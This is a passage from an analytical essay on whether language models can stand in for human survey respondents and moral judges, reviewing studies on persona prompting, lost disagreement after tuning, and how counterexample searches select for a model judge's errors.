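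The studies also differ on which group models represent least accurately. In Lutz and colleagues' data, personas of Black Americans were the closest to real opinions and White personas were the furthest away. The results may differ because some come from survey opinions and others from ratings of Reddit comments. Either way, a researcher can't assume that a model that represents a group well in one task will do so in another.

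### Answers to a values survey

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) described individual American respondents to the World Values Survey to a model, using up to eight traits such as age, education, income and religion. The model then answered 31 of the survey's questions as each person. They also asked the model the same questions without the traits, a control that many studies leave out.

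The traits made almost no difference. Llama-2-13B gave the person's actual answer 37.0% of the time without them and 36.6% with them, and Qwen3-4B went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would score 27.3%. The differences between groups also don't follow the pattern in the offensiveness ratings. Both models matched Black respondents less well than White ones, but adding the traits improved Qwen's score more for Black respondents, from 35.2% to 36.8%, than for White ones. Scores rose most for the least educated respondents, by 2 to 3 points in each model, though there were only 45 of them.

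Such a score is also a poor measure of whether a model represents a group, since a model can score higher by ignoring disagreement. Suppose that 60% of a group gives one answer and 40% the other. A model that always gives the majority's answer will match 60% of the people. A model that reproduces the split exactly, but assigns the answers to people at random, will match only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of them on average, even though a philosopher needs the second model to learn that the case divides the group.

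The 31 questions cover matters like trust in banks, immigration and the purpose of religion, and none is about whether an act is wrong. Both models are also small by the standards of late 2026. There is less evidence about large recent models, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quicker and a slower way of simulating respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The quicker way was at least as accurate, but the answers from both differed meaningfully from real people's.

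### Whether the answers fit together

When a principle covers several cases, a simulation could get the percentage who object in each case right and still mislead a philosopher about how many people reject the principle. Suppose that 40% of a population condemns the family that eats its dog and 40% condemns the woman who cleans her bathroom with the flag. If these are the same people, 60% of the population has no objection to the harm principle in either case. If they are entirely different people, only 20% has no objection.

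In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model reproduces the way answers to different questions correlate across groups. They had a small model, Phi-3 Mini, answer 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each as a member of ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and people from the Middle East. For every pair of questions with ordered answers, they calculated whether groups that score high on one also score high on the other, first for the real respondents and then for the simulated ones. The two resulting tables of correlations correlated at only .158. Two random halves of the human data correlated at .999, so noise in the survey doesn't explain the low figure.

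They also tested a version of the model that other researchers had trained further on posts from Reddit forums where members of a particular group answer questions. This version came closer than persona prompting to the real answers on individual questions for eight of the ten groups. Persona prompting often gave mostly one answer, while the Reddit version's answers were more varied, sometimes more than people's. But the links between its answers to different questions matched people's even less well (.090). It also had no advantage over persona prompting on the survey's questions about ethical values, the topic nearest to moral verdicts.

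A correlation across ten overlapping groups is a crude measure. If a model gives nearly the same average answer for every group, tiny chance differences between the averages will determine its correlations. The model would then fail to represent the groups because it barely distinguishes between them, not because it links the wrong opinions together.

### Personas in the Moral Machine

Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) ran the only test here with actual moral choices, in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* They took the Moral Machine's dilemmas, split the human players into groups by up to four traits, such as country, education and religiosity, and picked pairs of groups whose choices differed strongly. Then they gave models the matching personas and measured how far apart the simulated groups' choices were. If personas work, the pairs that differ most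 in real life should also differ most in the simulation.

Across six models, the simulated distances did not track the real ones. The correlation between them ranged from −.30 to .09, and from −.26 to .30 on a set of political questions. The instruction-tuned models did no better than their base versions on either set.

The result is weaker evidence against the personas than it seems, because the researchers kept only the pairs of groups that disagreed most. The distances within these pairs are all large and differ little, so even a good simulation could show a weak correlation. Groups defined by four shared traits can also be tiny, and tiny groups often look far apart by chance. The personas may also have had little to reproduce, since players' personal traits hardly mattered in the original study, although their countries did. A fairer test would use pairs from the whole range, including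 groups that agree, and would require a minimum number of players in each group.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that adding traits to personas made a model's internal states more alike from one persona to the next, when one would expect the extra traits to set them further apart. In Qwen-72B, personas with only an age and a gender were clearly distinct, with an average distance of 14.4. When the researchers added education, a decision-making style and a personal background, the average fell to 5.9. Longer descriptions of the same traits didn't help much either. With more than a thousand extra tokens, the persona that best matched human moral judgments went from 0.82 to 0.78 on the study's measure of agreement, and the worst stayed at 0.43.

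Telling the model more about the woman from Gdańsk may therefore make her sound more real without making her verdict on the doorstop more accurate. Gender was among the more reliable traits in the Moral Machine, but the best combination of traits changed with the model and the task, so a researcher would need human verdicts to find out which to use.

### Using more than a label

Even perfect information about every group would leave most of the disagreement about the dog story unexplained, because most of it was between people of the same city and class. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe a similar result by Hu and Collier, in which demographic traits explained only a small share of the variation in how people rate texts. A prompt like "You are a poor woman from Recife" can't identify which side of a 60–40 split a particular woman is on, however it is worded.

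Information about an individual can predict their answers better than demographic labels do. Occhipinti and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found this, one by Orlikowski and colleagues using a person's past ratings and one by Sorensen and colleagues using a person's stated values. For whole countries, models can be trained further on survey results. Taday Morocho and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues trained models on countries' answers to global surveys, and that the models' predictions came closer to the real distributions even for countries and questions that weren't in the training data. Training on survey answers is more direct than training on Reddit posts, because the data contains what the model has to predict, including how people's answers are split.

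Each of these has a drawback for a philosopher. A model that has learned how Poles answer survey questions may still wrongly predict how they would judge a case about a sealed jar and a secret. Using past verdicts means collecting them from real people. She might pay 200 people to judge 50 cases each and use their answers to predict what they would say about thousands more. That would be far cheaper than asking them about every case, but the predictions are likely to be worst for cases unlike the original 50.

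A prompt that states a person's values can supply much of the answer itself, a problem that also affected the simulated voters. If the prompt says that a person believes some harmless acts are wrong because they are degrading, the model will probably condemn the man with the doorstop, and it may well be right that the person would too. But the prompt has already said that the person rejects the harm principle, so the verdict adds only that they would find this act degrading. The philosopher still needs a survey to learn how many such people there are.

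## Why the model reports one verdict where people are divided

A philosopher who can't afford a survey can't replace it by asking a model a hundred times about the man with the doorstop. If the model answers "wrong" 95 times, the share of people who disagree could still be 5% or 50%.

### One respondent asked a hundred times

Among a hundred people, some give different verdicts because they differ in upbringing, religion and temperament. When one model answers a hundred times, every answer comes from the same probabilities, and only the random choice of tokens varies. Wu and Dreher (2026) point out in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* that further answers are repeated samples from one system, so they don't add independent respondents.

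A model's verdict may hardly vary when the same question is repeated. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* put 100 moral scenarios to five leading models three times each. Depending on the model and its settings, the verdict changed between runs on 0 to 7 of the scenarios. Three of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which limits variation, but the other two stayed within the same range.

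Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* that a model can be justifiably certain which label most people choose, even if 40% choose the other.

### How much of the gap is mere certainty

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) measured how much human disagreement models miss. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum about everyday quarrels, along with the verdicts in the comments. Because models were probably trained on the forum, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini retell each post in neutral terms and kept only the retellings that it never identified as forum material. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. Each model judged every dilemma as many times as people had. The error is the absolute value of the proxy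 gap, |m(x) − h(x)|, where m(x) and h(x) are the shares of model and human judgments that found the behaviour acceptable.

The best single models, all from OpenAI, had an average error of about 0.25, compared with 0.22 for a panel that took each answer from a randomly chosen model. On the most divided dilemmas, the errors rose to about 0.34 and 0.30, respectively. Giving the models personas based on the commenters' age and gender didn't help.

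We can judge whether 0.34 is a bad score by comparing it with the errors of two very simple judges. One always gives the majority's verdict. If the consensus level is *c*, its error in estimating the share of people who hold that verdict is 1 − *c*. The other always divides its answers evenly, so its error is *c* − 0.5. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five groups of almost equal size, with consensus levels from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1. The first two columns below give the simple judges' errors at the middle of each range. The models' figures for the other four groups follow from their overall averages, if "most divided" means the lowest group.

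| Dilemmas | Always the majority verdict | Always an even split | OpenAI models | Panel of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most divided fifth | .45 | .05 | .34 | .30 |
| Other four-fifths | .20 | .30 | .23 | .20 |
| All | .25 | .25 | .25 | .22 |

Overall, the OpenAI models did no better than a judge that ignores the dilemma and splits its answers evenly, but their errors were small where people agreed and large where they didn't. The majority judge shows the same pattern, so higher error on divided cases doesn't by itself show that a model misunderstands them. A model that gives the majority's verdict in 89% of its answers has an error of 0.34 on a 55–45 case.

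At a temperature of zero, a model gives the same answer every time, so its average error would be 0.25 even if it always sided with the majority. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 0.34. Roughly three-quarters of that error therefore comes from giving the same answer every time, and the remaining 0.09 comes from siding with the minority. If the minority verdicts were spread evenly over the five groups, there would be about 18 in every 100 dilemmas. There would be more if they were concentrated among the divided cases, where siding with the minority adds less error. At a temperature of 1, the model's answers varied and its error fell to 0.25.

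The published version, by Russo and colleagues (2026), has the same headline numbers as the 2025 version but drops a remark that models usually settled on "acceptable" when people were divided. The human verdicts are also reversed, from 63% of comments finding the behaviour acceptable and 27% unacceptable in the 2025 version to 27% acceptable and 63% unacceptable in the published one. It is therefore unclear which verdict the models favour when people are divided, which is a problem for any search that rewards the verdict "wrong".

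The later version also shows how much the way a story is told affects the models' verdicts. With the original posts, the models' verdicts were close to people's when over 90% of commenters supported the narrator, and much further away when over 90% condemned them. With the retold posts, the models' verdicts were about equally close to people's in both cases. However, people had judged the original posts rather than the retellings given to the models, so some of the measured error may come from details that GPT-4o-mini left out.

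### How tuning turns a small majority into near-certainty

The first stage of training rewards a model for reproducing divisions among writers, so it gives the model no reason to be so certain. Later training on human preferences works differently. Raters compare pairs of answers, a scoring program learns from their choices, and the model is adjusted to produce answers with high scores. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the base model. In the standard version of this method, the best possible share of "wrong" answers satisfies

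m / (1 − m) = m₀ / (1 − m₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where *m₀* is the base model's share, *p* is the share of raters who prefer the answer "wrong", and *β* is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose that *m₀* and *p* are both 0.6, so the odds for each are 1.5 to 1. With a strong penalty (β = 1), the tuned model's odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and it says "wrong" 69% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 86, and it says "wrong" 99% of the time, even though four in ten raters preferred the other answer. The tuned model would keep the base model's division only if the raters were evenly split. Real raters compare whole answers and may care more about tone than verdict, so the example shows the direction of the effect but little about its size.

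In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in 20 sets of human data, from opinion surveys to the Moral Machine. They described a population to each of 45 models, asked the model to predict how that population's answers were distributed, and compared the prediction with the real distribution. A perfect prediction scores 100, and spreading the answers evenly over the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Models predicted stated opinions better than choices in moral dilemmas.

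The researchers compared the base and tuned versions in 13 pairs of models. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people agreed, but lowered it where they were most divided. It stopped helping when disagreement, measured by normalized entropy (0 for unanimity, 1 for an even split), reached about 0.8. On a yes-or-no question, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24.

That is almost exactly the consensus level, c = 0.75, above which the majority judge's error (1 − c) is smaller than the even splitter's (c − 0.5). So the crossover is about where it would be if tuned models simply put all their probability on the majority answer and base models spread theirs evenly, although this calculation assumes two options and many of the questions had more. The best base model scored only 15.9, not far above an even spread. The study is good evidence that tuning removes variety,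 but weaker evidence that base models reflect how people divide.

Tuning still raised scores overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and removed 1.7 points by narrowing the spread of answers. They asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the narrowing affects a model's estimates of human opinion as well as its own verdicts. Training a Llama model on people's choices in psychology experiments preserved more of the spread, but that model scored 8.5 in total, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version.

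### Why one controversy survived in Singapore

The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Each persona had 14 traits, including age, education, religion and ethnicity, and the model answered 30 times as each person. The questions covered immigration and whether 19 acts are justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Averaged over all the questions, the simulated answers had only 24% of the standard deviation of the real ones.

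The table shows some of the moral questions, with the model answering a few questions at a time.

| Act | Standard deviation, people | Standard deviation, simulation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 2.99 | 2.08 | 70% |
| Fornication | 2.99 | 1.68 | 56% |
| Divorce | 2.86 | 1.24 | 43% |
| Abortion | 2.70 | 1.09 | 40% |
| Euthanasia | 3.17 | 1.18 | 37% |
| Death penalty | 2.99 | 0.64 | 21% |
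| Parents beating children | 2.48 | 0.48 | 19% |
| Benefit fraud | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0% |

On seven of the 19 acts, including theft, bribery and terrorism, the simulated answers didn't vary at all. Some of the human variation on terrorism is probably careless answering. But carelessness can hardly explain all of the variation on benefit fraud, which real Singaporeans rated 2.5 on average, while all 60,360 simulated answers were essentially 1. Training a model not to endorse wrongdoing may contribute to this uniformity. Hu and colleagues found that, on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often predicted people's answers less accurately than simply assuming an even spread.

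The Singapore researchers suggest that the model identifies homosexuality as the country's one active moral controversy. But Singaporeans' views on the death penalty have the same standard deviation, 2.99, and the simulation reproduced only 21% of that spread. Real disagreement is evidently not enough for the model to reproduce a divided public, even on a well-known topic.

The disagreement more likely came from the personas. Given someone's age and religion, a model can predict their view of homosexuality, and its prediction will differ for a young atheist and an elderly Muslim. Those traits are much less useful for predicting views on the death penalty, so the simulated answers are similar for everyone. In terms of the earlier formula, the simulation keeps some of the disagreement between groups and loses most of the disagreement within them. Fornication, divorce and abortion fit this pattern,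 since religions have well-known positions on all three. Suicide fits less well, because religions condemn it too and yet the simulation kept only 19% of the disagreement. Developers also train models to be especially careful about suicide, which may explain the low figure.

The 30 answers per persona would test this explanation. If it is right, each persona's answers should be nearly identical, even on homosexuality, and most of the variation should be between personas.

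It would also mean that the surviving disagreement is partly exaggerated. Keeping 70% of the standard deviation means keeping about 48% of the variance (calculated from unrounded figures). If all of that variance came from the 14 traits, the simulation would be accurate only if they explained nearly half of the variation in real attitudes, which is a lot to expect of them. A judge used in a search for counterexamples has no persona, so its verdicts could be uniform even on homosexuality.

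### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can also agree with the majority for reasons that few of them share. The reasons matter when testing the harm principle, because someone who condemns the man with the doorstop for hurting his father's other children hasn't supplied a counterexample.

Russo and colleagues compared the reasons as well as the verdicts. They used a model to extract the moral values from each explanation, then sorted 3,783 expressions into 60 values with five human annotators. The ten values the models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. The two lists shared nine values, so the models mostly appealed to the same common values as people, but much more often. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

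Differences in vocabulary probably explain some of this difference. Thousands of commenters wrote the human explanations, often in slang, while a handful of models wrote the others in tidy language that a program can easily label "autonomy" or "well-being". The difference is also smaller within individual dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means every explanation cites the same value and 1 means all values are equally common, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46.

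Wu and Dreher avoided the problem of vocabulary by asking for ratings. In their story, a doctor named Bauer learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never happened. Depending on the version, Bauer keeps quiet, reports the fraud inside the hospital, reports it to a regulator, or tells a newspaper. Two samples of 125 and 742 people, along with five models, rated Bauer's character and motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Bauer disclosed the fraud instead of keeping quiet, using the smaller sample for the human ratings.

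| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanted to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and models rated disclosing the fraud as showing better character. But people didn't think it made Bauer any kinder, and they suspected more hostility. The models rated Bauer as much more helpful for disclosing it, with little or no more malice. Differences in how people and models use the scale can't fully explain this, since stretching or shifting the models' ratings wouldn't turn a large rise in helpfulness into no change.

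The study covers one story, and most of the models were outdated when it appeared in September 2026. A model's rating of a motive also doesn't show what produced its rating of character. Still, the result suggests one reason a model might not reproduce people's disagreement. If people see both duty and spite in the same act, some will give more weight to the duty and others to the spite, and their verdicts will differ. If a model detects almost no spite, the weight given to spite matters less, so its verdicts would vary less.

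### Whether reasoning restores the disagreement

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five models agreed with one another about as much with their reasoning mode on as with it off, even though writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering might be expected to bring up considerations on both sides. Across 100 scenarios, agreement was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

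The five models initially disagreed on 21 scenarios, including versions of Footbridge, harmless taboos and torture to find a bomb. On these scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. The study rightly calls this result suggestive, since it wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Also, because these scenarios were selected for initial disagreement, some would show more agreement the second time by chance, even if reasoning did nothing. With reasoning, a model dissented in four of the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous.

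Reasoning changed a model's verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios and its stated ethical theory in 9% to 19%. The study collected no human verdicts, but if people are divided on the Footbridge dilemma, models that converge on one answer are becoming less representative of them.

Ni and colleagues tested directly whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement. Their data came from people who had labelled posts for hate speech or emotion and chosen between chatbot replies. People disagree on these tasks, though none involves a moral verdict on an act. The researchers compared ordinary tuned models with models trained to reason on problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. On the most divided items, the reasoning models predicted better in 9 of 50 matched comparisons. Forcing them to think longer rarely helped.

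Step-by-step reasoning doesn't necessarily cause a model to report one verdict. When Ni and colleagues told the ordinary tuned models to reason before answering, their predictions for divided items improved in 70% of comparisons. The researchers also read 40 examples in which these models disagreed with models trained on checkable answers. In 85% of them, the model trained on checkable answers focused on the labelling instructions and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary tuned model took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on problems with one right answer may be poor preparation for questions without one. Hu and colleagues, however, found no meaningful gain from either kind of reasoning, and reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 40.8 to 39.5.

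How the question was asked mattered more than the reasoning. Asking a model what percentage of people would choose a label gave better predictions than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. This held in 98% of comparisons on divided items, which agrees with what Dillion and colleagues found for moral scenarios. Small models that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of people's labels also beat the best large-model result on the divided items in four of the five datasets.

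### Lending the model other people's values

Russo and colleagues propose a repair that uses human data in a different way. Dynamic Moral Profiling gives the model a new set of priorities for each answer, drawn from the reasons that people have actually given. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values occurs in people's explanations, over the whole forum and within each topic.
2. For each topic, estimate the frequencies by combining the topic's own counts with the overall ones. A setting called α controls how strongly the overall frequencies pull on the estimate.
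3. Draw a few values at random according to those frequencies, and give each a weight. The result is one moral profile, for instance mostly honesty with some loyalty.
4. Tell the model to judge the dilemma entirely by this profile. Then draw another profile and ask again.

For the man with the doorstop, a profile built on respect might produce "wrong", and one built on autonomy might produce "not wrong". The share of each verdict would then depend partly on how often people appeal to each value, and less on the model's own bias towards one of them.

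The reported average error fell from 22 percentage points for the panel of models to 8 overall, and from 31 to 5 on the most divided dilemmas. Random noise can't explain the overall result, since a judge that always splits its answers evenly has an average error of 25 points.

The figure of 5 points is hard to believe, however. If people were evenly split and the method had exactly the right probability of each verdict, chance alone would still put the model's share about 7 points from an even split on average with 32 independent answers. An average of 5 is therefore lower than even a perfect method should produce, unless the divided dilemmas had far more judgments than the rest or the answers weren't independent.

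The overall figure is also optimistic, because Russo and colleagues tried five values of α and reported the best. The others gave errors of 11.6 to 18.2 points, so the method's accuracy depends on a setting that the user has to choose. The fairest estimate of what the method can do comes from a test on 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, where its error was 11 points, compared with 24 for the panel.

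The method doesn't need human verdicts on each new dilemma, so it would be easy to apply to thousands of cases. But somebody must first collect many explanations from the population in question and sort them by topic. The Reddit explanations come from mostly Western, English-speaking users. Nobody has a comparable collection from the night school in Recife, and using the Reddit profiles there would replace the model's values with those of another unrepresentative group.

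The 60 values also omit purity and sanctity, which matter a great deal for harmless offences, though they include punctuality, convenience and artistic integrity. A profile drawn from this list cannot directly represent someone who condemns the family because eating its dog was degrading. Russo and colleagues did try profiles based on six broader moral categories, including purity, but these did not improve on the existing methods. People who argue about weddings and unpaid loans on Reddit may seldom mention purity, so their explanations would be of little use for working out how often it should count.

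## How a search finds cases that convince the model but not people

A search for counterexamples goes through hundreds or thousands of cases and keeps the few that the judge condemns most. Some of these score highly because people would condemn the act too, and others because the judge is wrong about what people would say. A longer search has more of the judge's mistakes to choose from. A judge can therefore be right about nearly every ordinary case and still be wrong about many of the cases a search returns.

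A language-model judge can mislead a philosopher in three ways. It can make a case that divides people look like one they agree on, or make one group's verdict look like everyone's. It can also cause the search to discard a good counterexample because it does not rate the act as wrong.

### How much of the winning score is error

Suppose that people rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and that *t* is their average rating. The judge's rating is

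s = t + e

where *e* is the judge's error. Across the candidate cases, let *t* and *e* be independent and follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and let the errors average zero. The case with the highest *s* probably has both a high *t* and a high *e*. Since the two vary in exactly the same way, neither is likelier to be responsible for a high total, and on average each supplies half of the winner's lead over a typical case. If their standard deviations differ, the expected share of the lead that is error is

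σ_e² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

where σ_t is the standard deviation of people's average ratings across the cases and σ_e is that of the errors.

Suppose people rate a typical act 3, and the standard deviations of their ratings across acts and of the judge's errors are both 1 point. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the judge's ratings is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The judge's top-rated case therefore scores 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6 points, above a typical act, and half of that is error. The judge rates the case about 7.6, and people would rate it about 5.3.

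| Cases searched | Judge's rating of the winner | People's rating of the winner | People's rating of the case they condemn most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Under these assumptions, a longer search helps, because people's rating of the winner still rises. But the judge's overestimate of that rating also grows, from 1.1 points to 2.7, and the search usually misses the case that people condemn most.

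Asking the judge again removes only some of the error. If the search selected a case partly because ten sampled answers happened to come out "wrong", ten fresh answers will correct for that luck. But *e* also includes the lasting difference between the model and people, which the fresh answers will repeat.

A defender of model judges could reply that real errors are much smaller than this. In the study by Dillion and colleagues, GPT-5's ratings correlated with Americans' average ratings at .97. People share a fraction *r²* of the winner's lead in this setup. Since .97² is .94, only 6% of the lead would be error.

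However, that correlation comes from a list that includes both cruelty and kindness. If people's average ratings on such a list have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.63 will correlate with them at .97. A search that tests the harm principle compares only harmless acts, and people's ratings of those may be much closer together. If their standard deviation is also 0.63, half of the winner's lead is error again, even though the judge is as accurate as before.

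Assuming that errors are the same size everywhere also makes the judge look better than it is. Across 204 scenarios and four models, Dillion and colleagues found that when the standard deviation of people's ratings was one point higher, the models' error was about one point higher too. Some of that increase is noise, because a sample's average is less precise when people disagree. But if the judge does make its largest errors on contested cases, a search that selects for large errors will select those cases.

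### When a 60–40 split scores as high as near-unanimity

So far, the judge's score has risen with people's condemnation. But tuned models often give nearly the same answer every time, even where people are divided. When that happens, the score is about the same whether people split 60–40 or nearly all agree.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 harmless cases. In 20 of them, 95% of people condemn the act. In 180, 60% do, and in the other 800, only 20% do. In every case, 99% of the judge's answers match the majority view, so *m(x)* is 0.99 for the first 200 cases and 0.01 for the rest. The top 200 are tied, and 180 of them are contested. A philosopher who picks one of the 200 at random can expect about 64% of people to condemn the act, although the judge's score suggests that almost everyone would.

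Searching longer doesn't help, because 10,000 cases of the same kind would produce 2,000 tied winners in the same proportions. Writing variations on the winners doesn't help either, because a variation that raises agreement from 60% to 90% gets no higher score. The judge in this example is never wrong about what most people think, so it would get a perfect score on a test of whether it matches the majority verdict.

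The proportions are invented, but prompts that ask for dilemmas without an obvious answer make contested cases more common. A contested case may still count against a principle, depending on one's view of counterexamples, but either way the philosopher needs to know that it is contested.

Models tend to give many cases the same score. In the comparison that Ohio State University describes, one model used only nine different scores for 60 situations, so at least seven situations must have shared a score. The other model used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Part of the difference arises because the human ratings are averages, and an average of many ratings can take far more values than a single rating. Ties are still a problem for a search program, which has to rank cases by the judge's scores and can't order those that are tied.

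### One group's verdict as everyone's

The size of the judge's error depends on whose ratings count as correct. Suppose a judge copies one group's ratings perfectly. Every winning case is then a real counterexample for that group. Now suppose a second group's ratings of the candidate cases vary just as much and correlate with the first group's at .5. If the first group rates a case three standard deviations above average, the second group will, on average, rate it only one and a half above. Measured against the second group's ratings, whatever is peculiar to the first group is error, and the search selects for it as it does for any other error.

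*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a nationally representative sample of American adults. Most of the models gave more weight than the average American to the values that liberals stress and less to those that conservatives stress, which suggests that a search might favour liberal views within the United States. The more capable models deviated more, so the results don't support the hope that better models will solve the problem by themselves. The study used few questions and few answers per model, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

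Suppose a philosopher is testing the principle that *adult children should respect their parents' wishes about whom they marry*. A generator writes a case in which a daughter marries a man of another religion after her parents have forbidden it. A judge that gives little weight to authority will probably side with the daughter, and the program will record a counterexample. Many religious parents, in the United States and elsewhere, would say the case shows why the principle is right. The record contains only the case and a score, so the philosopher can't learn from it that these parents would disagree.

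### The counterexample that the search throws away

Suppose 85% of people condemn the man who uses his father's ashes as a doorstop, but the judge excuses him in 95% of its answers. The case scores 0.05, so the search discards it in the first round, before the generator can write variations on it. If the judge excuses every harmless act, the search finds nothing, and the philosopher may conclude that the harm principle has survived a severe test.

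A missed counterexample is harder to catch than a false one. The philosopher can check the top 20 cases by showing them to people, but a missed counterexample is among the hundreds of cases that nobody looks at. If 1% of the discarded cases are real counterexamples, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including one, and she would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance.

Models seem to share the relevant intuition about the best-known stories. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless acts that people condemn. The models' judgments were similar to people's but slightly more lenient. Their ratings of how wrong an act was depended on their ratings of how much it would bother them, not how harmful it was. Haidt and colleagues had found much the same in many of the people they interviewed.

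A slightly lenient judge would still condemn an act that 95% of people condemn, but it could easily excuse one that 55% condemn, and if it is also very consistent, it will do so almost every time. The search would therefore lose mainly contested cases. The losses could be worse for less familiar acts. Psychologists have written about the dog story for decades, so a model may have learned how people react to that particular story, but it has no such record for a newly invented story about a jar of ashes.

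The models' tendency to answer "no" can also hide counterexamples to the harm principle when the program's question is "Was this act wrong?" and create them when it is "Was this act acceptable?"

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that found that models also favour inaction over action in moral dilemmas. This would distort a test of the principle that *letting someone die is as bad as killing them*. A judge that favours inaction more than people do will too readily condemn the killer and excuse the bystander, so the program will report more counterexamples than people would accept.

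### What happened when people checked the counterexamples

Drucker and Mahowald provide the best direct evidence that a model accepts counterexamples that people reject. Their model judge accepted 60% of a set of counterexamples, while the human raters accepted 32% on average. They worked with definitions of ten nouns and ten verbs, including *neighbor*, *expert*, *to lie* and *to forgive*. Each chain of counterexamples and revisions began with a simple definition written by a philosopher, such as "A game is an activity done for fun." Revisions were not allowed to change the subject, make the definition trivial or just list exceptions.

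Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the revisions in 1,200 rounds, which were arranged in chains of ten. In another 6,000 rounds, arranged in chains of 50, three models from different companies took turns at random. The human raters saw 60 counterexamples, all from early rounds of the Opus chains. They judged whether the definition really got each case wrong, either by including something it should exclude or by excluding something it should include.

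The published totals are enough to calculate how often people agreed when the model accepted a counterexample. The model accepted 36 of the 60 items (60%). Five people rated each item, which gives 180 human judgments of the accepted items. People rejected the counterexample in 96 of these judgments and accepted it in the other 84.

| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
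| Model accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Model rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

By this calculation, a human rater accepted 47% of the counterexamples that the model accepted and 10% of those it rejected. The model was therefore a useful filter. Keeping only the counterexamples it accepted would raise the human acceptance rate from 32% to 47%, but would discard 12 of the 96 that the human rater accepted. The rater would still reject slightly more than half of those kept.

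The model accepted children's make-believe with no fixed rules as a counterexample to a definition of *game*. Four of the five people said that such play isn't a game. The model replied that it counts as one in psychology, game theory and ordinary usage. Earlier, the model and all five people had accepted a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself as a counterexample to the definition of a game as something done for fun.

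The raters often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between .10 and .38, and the model paired with each person scored between .23 and .46. The model agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with one another, so its disagreement with any one of them doesn't show that it was mistaken. But its 108 disagreements with people split 96 to 12, and they would have split more evenly if the model had been just one more opinionated rater.

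A judge that was equally lenient about every case would still rank the cases correctly, so a search would still pick the right one. But this judge also ranked cases imperfectly, and its ratings of each counterexample's importance correlated at .59 with the human consensus. If a search kept a case that was three standard deviations above average on the model's ratings, we would expect it to be about 1.8 standard deviations above average on people's.

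The counterexamples also got worse as the chains went on. The model judge rated 69% of the first counterexamples in the Opus chains valid, compared with 42% to 50% of the next two and 17% to 30% of the last five. In the chains with several models, the rate fell from 48% to 9% over 50 rounds. The definitions in those chains grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, also rated by the model, stopped improving after the second round.

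Selection may explain why later counterexamples deserve less trust. Each successful repair removes a real flaw, so the remaining candidates differ less in actual quality, while the judge's errors stay as large as before. Error therefore accounts for more of a high score. This is an inference, because people rated counterexamples only from early rounds. The judge's falling acceptance rates also show that its verdicts reflected much of the decline.

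The loop didn't use the judge's scores to choose counterexamples, either. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed them afterwards, so these results come from a single attempt per round. A program that keeps the best of 1,000 attempts selects far more strongly for cases the judge scores highly. However, the same model wrote and judged the 60 cases, and a case that seems convincing to the model that wrote it may well convince another copy of that model. A different judge might have accepted fewer.

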